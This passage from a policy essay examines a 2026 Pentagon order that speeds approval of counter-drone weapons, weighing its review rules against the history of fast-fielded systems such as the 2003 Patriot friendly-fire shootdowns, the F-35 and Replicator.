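Ten days is plenty of time for lawyers to review a jammer much like one they approved last year. For an interceptor that picks its own targets, the limit matters less than who decides when lawyers have the information that starts the ten days. If the programme office decides, lawyers may have to give an opinion without knowing how often the interceptor mistakes a light aircraft for a drone. They can take longer, though, because the limit applies only "generally".

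ExecutiveGov adds that non-weapon systems, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review. This is sensible for a microphone that only alerts a guard. But if its signal is also used to aim an automatic gun, lawyers should review the microphone as part of the gun.

### Reuse, interim approval and silence

ExecutiveGov reports that when another service or federal agency has already cleared a component, a use or a test result, officials must use that work to speed up approval for commanders who face "the same threat". A small quadcopter is the same threat on radar whether it is over an empty range or a crowded stadium, but the risks of shooting it down differ.

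Approved components can also fail when connected. A radar that updates a drone's position every two seconds and a gun designed for ten updates a second may each work alone but miss the drone when used together. In June the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) replaced an earlier plan to study how the services were following the task force's guidance. The new study should show whether such problems are common, but it may reveal less about how officials apply orders like this one.

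Officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to "low or manageable" risk. "Manageable" could mean that the gun is safe only with a trained sergeant standing next to it, in which case the approval should require one. An interim approval also needs an end date, because the programme office has less reason to finish the remaining work once troops have the weapon.

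If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the request is not automatically approved, but the requester must notify Hegseth's office. This may be the best rule in the order, because it exposes requests that are simply sitting in a queue and lets an official who has a good reason for needing more time explain the delay.

### What the corrected copy removed

On 5 November Hegseth issued a corrected copy. The first version had mentioned a deputy general counsel who would cover the unmanned-systems portfolio manager's programmes and keep legal support "consistent, timely, and effective". According to Vincent, the new copy no longer mentions that lawyer. Components now send completed legal reviews to the general counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser.

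This probably changes the reviews little, because the lawyers finish them before the adviser gets them. But the adviser works for an organisation whose job is to get equipment to troops quickly, and may now be the first to notice that a review isn't thorough enough.

The correction also deleted a line saying that "a fielding review" would be coordinated with the deputy general counsel's help. If this meant the senior review under Directive 3000.09, the deletion has no effect, since the directive still requires that review. The deletion matters more if Hegseth had planned a separate final check for counter-drone weapons. Many of them are exempt from senior review, so that check might have been the only time anyone looked at the safety, cybersecurity and legal findings together. The only explanation given, in a footnote, is that the correction removes references to the lawyer's post, and the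 Pentagon did not immediately answer when Vincent asked about the reason.

### Refusals need reasons, but approvals may not

An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. In the corrected copy, Hegseth also tells officials to record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Neither the department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, nor the press accounts of the order mention a similar duty to explain approvals.

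Approvals leave some record. The military's safety standard requires a named official to accept any remaining risk, and another official signs the authority to operate. But neither official has to send the task force the signed approval with an account of which tests they relied on and what was missing.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a new jammer will interfere with an airport's landing equipment. A reviewer who refuses the request must write an explanation this week and perhaps defend it to Hegseth's staff. If the reviewer approves it, there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody will ever ask about the decision. Even a conscientious reviewer with 30 other requests will feel pressure to approve.

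The task force will also get a one-sided record, because it can count how often the Army's safety board refuses a request but not how often the board approves one on weak evidence. Officials must write down the harm from delay, but nobody has to write down the added chance of failure.

Hegseth had a reason to require an explanation for refusals but not for approvals. Refusing used to be the safe choice for an official, since nobody blamed the safety board when drones attacked a base that was waiting for a jammer. Requiring officials to explain refusals corrects that but creates a new bias toward approval. He could remove most of this bias and keep the correction by also asking for half a page with each approval, stating what earlier evidence the official used, how the new site differs and what testing remains.

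### What the order leaves alone

The order does not change the rules on when troops may use counter-drone weapons, and it does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. In the United States, the main rules come from section 130i of title 10 of the US Code, which allows the department to act against drones that threaten certain facilities. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Hegseth wrote that the department would not take unjustified risks with new technology.

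Hegseth had already relaxed the rules for using weapons against drones in a separate memorandum of 8 December 2025. According to the Department of War's fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, it replaced about ten older memoranda and gave commanders more discretion to stop drones over their bases. Less than a year later, he ordered faster approval of the weapons they use. Each change can be reasonable by itself, but an official who relaxes one check because the other is strict needs to know that both have been relaxed.

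The September order mostly covers defensive equipment, such as jammers and supervised guns that defend bases, much of which is exempt from senior review. But a drone that hovers over a base for two hours taking photographs is not clearly a "time-critical" attack, so a gun designed to select and shoot down such drones by itself might fall outside the exemption and need senior review, even with an operator ready to stop it. The order contains no new exemption for such a gun.

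### The case for speed

Drones are now a common nuisance over American soil and occasionally a serious danger. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t wait for a disaster to develop strong US counter-drone capabilities* cites official reports of more than 27,000 drones near the southern border in the second half of 2024, about 150 a day. Unknown drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in late 2023 and more recently over Barksdale, which houses key parts of the nuclear command system. Vincent reports that some incursions over sensitive sites apparently involved coordinated swarms that stayed for long periods. Ukraine's attack on parked aircraft at Russian airfields in June 2025 showed how vulnerable an unprepared base is to cheap drones.

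Drone sightings near US airports also rose, from 320 in January to March 2026 to 601 in April to June (Khan 2026, *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?*).

Leaving a base's request for a jammer in a queue is a choice to keep the base at risk. Reviewers usually leave out that risk, because they compare the risk of using a weapon with a world in which nothing goes wrong. The task force's director, Ross, said in the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations* that many people discuss the danger of acting, but that he wanted "to think about the risk of inaction".

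According to Kommersant, Hegseth complained that approvals ran one after another in separate offices. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a jammer needs three months for its authority to operate, four for its frequencies, three for its safety review and two for its legal review. Run one after another, these approvals take a year. If only the legal review has to wait for another office's findings, in this case the safety board's, the approvals can run in parallel and finish in five months, with each office still seeing all the evidence it saw before.

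If 60 bases are waiting for the jammer, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a damaging drone attack in any month, about four such attacks would be expected during the seven months saved. If the jammer would stop half of them, the old sequence would lead to about two more damaging attacks, with no benefit from the longer wait.

Tactics also change much faster than approvals. A task force member told CTC West Point that the 72-hour or seven-day cycle people describe in Ukraine refers to changes in frequencies and in how troops use their equipment, not to new equipment. This is a strong argument for approving frequencies faster but a weaker one for shortening the safety review of a new interceptor, because even a ten-day review is too slow to follow a three-day cycle. Reviewers could instead approve a range of frequencies and tactics in advance.

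### What the critics reply

Critics first question the evidence of danger, because a drone sighting is not an attack. Khan mentions a pilot who reported a possible collision with a drone near New York's JFK airport in June, but inspectors found no sign of one. HSToday's *Why National Unmanned Aircraft System Policy Must Lead with Integration* reports that the 2024 alarm over New Jersey led to many investigations, but very few found a real threat. It also warns that organisations may rush to buy counter-drone equipment without working out what risks they face. The flights over bases such as Langley are fewer, but they are better evidence for Hegseth's case.

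The department may not have a good estimate of the size of the threat. Six weeks after the order, the task force was asking intelligence agencies for help assessing real-world threats (Vincent, 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*). Without those assessments, officials who must weigh the risk of delay at a particular base will have to guess.

Weapons reviews may also have caused less of the delay than the order implies. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found conflicting lists of which facilities the law on counter-drone action covers. A commander who does not know whether a base is covered may hesitate to use a jammer, however quickly it arrives. Hegseth recognised part of this problem, since under the order, delivering a system counts as success only if troops have the permission and training to use it. The department has said that authority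 to operate took months, but its release gives no average times for safety or legal reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the order will save on those reviews.

The most awkward case for the department occurred in El Paso, Texas, on 9 February 2026, when border officers used a Pentagon laser at Fort Bliss to shoot down what they took to be drug cartels' drones, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. The targets were metallic party balloons. The Federal Aviation Administration then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's international airport.

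The incident happened before the September order, and people, not an autonomous weapon, chose the target, so it is not evidence that the order is unsafe. It does show that a mistake with a purely defensive weapon can disrupt a city, and it supports Khan's complaint that current equipment cannot reliably distinguish a hobbyist from an attacker. Khan wants faster action, but if the complaint is right, approving that equipment sooner will give operators more alarms they cannot interpret.

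Civilian agencies may now catch some of these problems. Singsit (2026) reports in *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* that five federal departments agreed on 9 November on a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before deployment.

The task force could use the standard testing guidelines it adopted in March to test each system thoroughly against balloons, birds and hobby drones. The reuse rule would then require every service to use the results, so one long test could replace several short ones. The services would still need to test whatever differs at their own sites.

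## What happened when weapons were fielded quickly

It is too soon to measure the effects of Hegseth's orders, but the US military has often fielded equipment quickly or with known gaps in its testing. The best-documented accidents involve the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Army had first fielded Patriot in 1984, so the system as a whole was not rushed, but during the invasion it still had a fault that earlier tests had revealed and nobody had fully fixed.

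### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptors at those classified as hostile. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so today it would be called operator-supervised.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, and when it entered service the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. Attitudes changed after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley, an Army psychologist, warned in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode, but the Army later reduced its crews' training and experience.

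Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery had also sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. Its crew believed they were firing in self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

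The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), listed eight contributory factors. Several concerned what Patriot's software and crew had been prepared for:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought the Army should have based them on the missiles Iraq was known to have.
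- The crew had trained on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted way of identifying friendly aircraft.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its cockpit did not display.

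The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The board put the time available at about a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds.

After this accident, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that they could check a target before firing. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare them, but because the battery was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to a Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

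Central Command's summary gives a different account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and the centre ordered two launches. Each site's report made operators at the other sites more confident. But the sightings may not have been independent, since the same interference or software could have caused all three errors.

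### What the tests had and had not covered

A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software could misclassify aircraft, so a shortened test was not the main cause of the shootdowns. According to Hawley, developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and the findings did not reach operator training. The people running the programme assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but no one had tested whether they could.

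That missing test is the clearest gap in the evidence. Crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened their ability to keep track of aircraft. A realistic trial with a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment was switched off might have exposed both weaknesses.

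Random test flights would probably not have produced a friendly-fire shootdown. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties during the 30-day campaign. Two shootdowns amount to roughly one in 20,500 sorties, so a test with 300 ordinary friendly flights would have had about a 1.5 per cent chance of producing one. Many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did was higher. Even so, testers would have needed to create the dangerous conditions deliberately.

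The same figures show how a rare error can matter. Friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for each of the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged. Patriot almost certainly stopped all nine missiles, but two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 per cent, killed friendly aircrew.

The board called the missile defence a substantial success but identified three shortfalls. The encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units did not reliably share what they saw. Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

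Fielding the system quickly contributed to the deaths. The Army sent a battery into combat before its communications equipment had arrived, and it relied on operators to catch the software's mistakes although nobody had measured how well they could do so. Broken equipment on the Tornado, the aircraft's route and the rules of engagement also contributed. The inquiries do not support blaming the deaths on any one shortened review.

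Today's senior review might not have helped either, because a supervised Patriot defending an occupied base would probably be exempt. Hawley adds that a long-standing requirement for "positive human control" had little effect, because officials could claim to meet it by putting somebody at the controls.

After 2003 the Army improved supervision of firing decisions and taught crews to question the software. But when soldiers tested new software in 2006, Hawley's team again saw simulated friendly-fire incidents and poorly prepared crews. The request to release the software mostly did not address these problems. By 2007 the Army had still not acted on a 2005 recommendation from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to test air defences in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft.

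In ground tests of a later version, DOT&E found that Patriot still sometimes misclassified targets or engaged ones it should have left alone. Earlier tests had found the same fault, but it had not been fixed. The Army also dropped parts of a related operational evaluation because it lacked time and money.

Similar conditions contributed to an accident at sea in December 2024, although sailors, not software, decided to fire. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* launched missiles at two American jets, hitting one and forcing its crew to eject, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Investigators also found faults in the ship's identification equipment, according to Militarnyi.

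### A missile that failed its tests but worked in Iraq

The invasion also provides evidence for fielding a weapon early. Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, had missed one of ten targets in developmental testing. When soldiers operated it in four operational tests between February and May 2002, it destroyed only two of five. Boese (2002) reports in *PAC-3 Production to Continue Despite Program Shortcomings* that one interceptor missed, another hit its target without destroying it, and a missile failed to launch in three of the tests.

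General Ronald Kadish, who ran US missile defence, recommended continuing to deploy it because the United States had nothing equivalent. He kept production low while engineers worked on the faults. FlightGlobal reported that the programme planned to demonstrate the fixes in the summer and autumn of 2003, which turned out to be after the invasion.

The Defense Science Board judged that both types of interceptor worked well in Iraq, so Kadish's decision looks sound, but the evidence is limited. Even nine successes out of nine would rule out only a failure rate above about 28 per cent, and the older interceptor handled most of the engagements. The decision was easier because the known faults mostly made the missile fail to fire or to destroy its target, and because troops could keep using older interceptors alongside it. A fault that made the system target friendly aircraft would have called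 for much more caution.

### Buying the F-35 before testing ended

The F-35 fighter is the best-known American example of overlap between production and testing. The Pentagon started the programme in 2001, finished the initial operational tests in September 2023 and approved full-rate production in March 2024. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024), it had already delivered more than 900 aircraft, over a third of the planned total, by May 2023. Factories had been working at or near the full rate for several years, so the approval came too late to control how many aircraft they built.

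Aircraft built before testing ends may need modifications later. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) warned that retrofits could become more expensive as more aircraft left the factory. In 2013, GAO reported that reworking F-35s from the first ten production batches was estimated to cost about $1.7 billion. Frank Kendall, then a senior acquisition official, had called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice", a remark quoted in POGO's *Future F-35 Upgrades Send Program into Tailspin*.

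Some faults cost more because officials decide it is too late to correct them. In 2008 the F-35's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, found that the aircraft's cooling system needed more air from the engine than planned. When Lockheed asked for a new engine design in 2013, officials refused because engineers had already completed and verified the existing one. GAO says the extra wear and maintenance have added $38 billion to the estimated lifetime cost. The decision shows how hard it is to change a design once a programme has committed to it, although the overlap between development and production did not cause the cooling problem.

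Despite early production, the programme was more than a decade late and $209 billion over its original cost by 2024. Much of the delay in testing came from a simulator that took years longer than planned. Stopping production until the simulator was ready would have left the services with older aircraft, which was a reason to continue.

The F-35 provides strong evidence that overlapping development and production can be expensive, but little evidence about attacks on the wrong target, because a pilot flies it and decides when to fire. Some of its costs would be lower for a small drone, because copying corrected recognition software to 1,000 drones is much cheaper than replacing parts in 1,000 fighters. But a software correction cannot undo a mistaken attack, such as one that has already destroyed a bus.

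### Fast programmes that mostly worked

The Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, went to Afghanistan in October 2001, about five years before its planned operational tests. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002* credits it with supplying a large volume of imagery and mentions anecdotal evidence that it influenced decisions. Two of the three deployed aircraft crashed, one because of an assembly defect and the other because of a suspected engine failure.

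Because the drone carried no weapons, most of the risk was to expensive equipment. But the deployment also made later testing harder. Work supporting the war largely replaced flight tests at the drone's home base, and crashes destroyed the programme's only four cameras of one type. A service that deploys its prototypes may therefore have too few left to test.

In the same report, the test director supported getting new equipment to troops quickly but worried about pressure to deploy weapons without adequate tests. He wrote that blaming testers for delays was "akin to shooting the messenger". He acknowledged that testing was too slow and asked for more staff, better ranges and earlier involvement by ordinary troops.

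Mine-resistant vehicles are a clearer success. From 2007 the Pentagon rushed thousands of these heavily armoured trucks to Iraq to protect troops from roadside bombs. It bought them from several companies and started production before it had finished operational testing, but still tested them against explosions. GAO later credited the programme's success partly to proven technology and a short list of requirements.

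The trucks' main purpose was to protect their occupants from bombs, and engineers could test that directly by setting off bombs under them. When the military began using the trucks on Afghanistan's rough roads, many were too heavy, so the Pentagon bought a lighter version. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan have argued that the heaviest vehicles saved few more lives than cheaper armoured ones, which makes the programme's cost harder to defend than its speed.

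The land-based Phalanx is closer to an autonomous targeting system. In 2005 the Army put the Navy's gun on trailers and sent it to Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. The Navy had already used the gun for about 25 years. The new targets were small and flew on predictable paths, which made them much easier to tell from aircraft than a missile diving at a radar. The Army also used shells that destroy themselves in the air, which reduced the danger to people below. There is much less public evidence on how often the gun made mistakes than on how often Patriot did.

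### Replicator and the Navy's drone boats

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. The Pentagon sped up funding and purchasing, and mostly chose designs companies had already developed, including the Switchblade 600 and a version of the Altius. By the deadline the programme had delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands, according to press reports, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the work.

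The shortfall shows that quick decisions in Washington do not guarantee quick deliveries. It is weak evidence about the weapons reviews, because any drones that counted as semi-autonomous did not need senior review.

Navy drone boats failed more visibly in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen stopped in the water during a trial off California in May, after their software rejected commands and switched them to idle as a precaution. Reuters reported that in a July test one boat stalled and another ran into it. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water.

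None of these boats attacked the wrong target, and all the failures happened before combat. The failures do show that a precaution can create a new danger. Stopping may be safest for a boat on its own, but not when another boat is coming up behind it.

### How strong the evidence is

The table separates what happened from how confidently anyone can attribute it to a shortened gate.

| Case | Gate shortened or weakened | Evidence lost | Outcome | Strength of the causal claim |
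|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Follow-up to operational tests; crew training; preparation for combat | Whether operators could catch the software's mistakes | Two friendly aircraft shot down, three deaths | Moderate as one condition among several; weak as the sole cause |
| PAC-3 interceptor | Deployment before successful operational tests | Proof that the fixes worked | Good results in a few engagements | Moderate that early deployment helped |
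| F-35 | Production overlapped with testing | Full operational results before most early purchases | Retrofits and higher costs | Strong for cost; almost none for wrong attacks |
| Global Hawk | Operational testing came after deployment | Reliability data; later, test flights and cameras | Useful imagery, two aircraft lost | Strong for the lost testing; weak for the crashes |
| Mine-resistant vehicles | Production overlapped with operational testing | Performance on other terrain | Quick protection against bombs | Strong for speed; disputed for lives saved |
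| Land-based Phalanx | Much of a normal development programme | Little for a known gun; more for its new setting | Working defence for bases | Moderate, with few public figures |
| Replicator | Funding and purchasing | Unclear | Hundreds of drones instead of thousands | Weak |

These cases are not a fair sample of fast programmes, because failures are investigated more often than successes. After the Patriot shootdowns, the British and American militaries held inquiries, and the Defense Science Board and Hawley's team followed with studies. A drone that works is rarely investigated. Counting well-known accidents would therefore make fast fielding look more dangerous than it is.

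Secrecy can bias the evidence in the other direction by hiding failures. The full Defense Science Board report, the Air Force's report on Global Hawk in Afghanistan, and the final F-35 test report are all classified. The shooting at balloons in El Paso and the strike on the school in Minab do not make up for this missing evidence, because neither is a documented failure of an autonomous weapon.

Near misses leave even less evidence. Hawley mentions several reports that Patriot's automatic mode almost caused friendly-fire accidents in 1991, but the reports are anecdotal, so nobody can say how often this happened.
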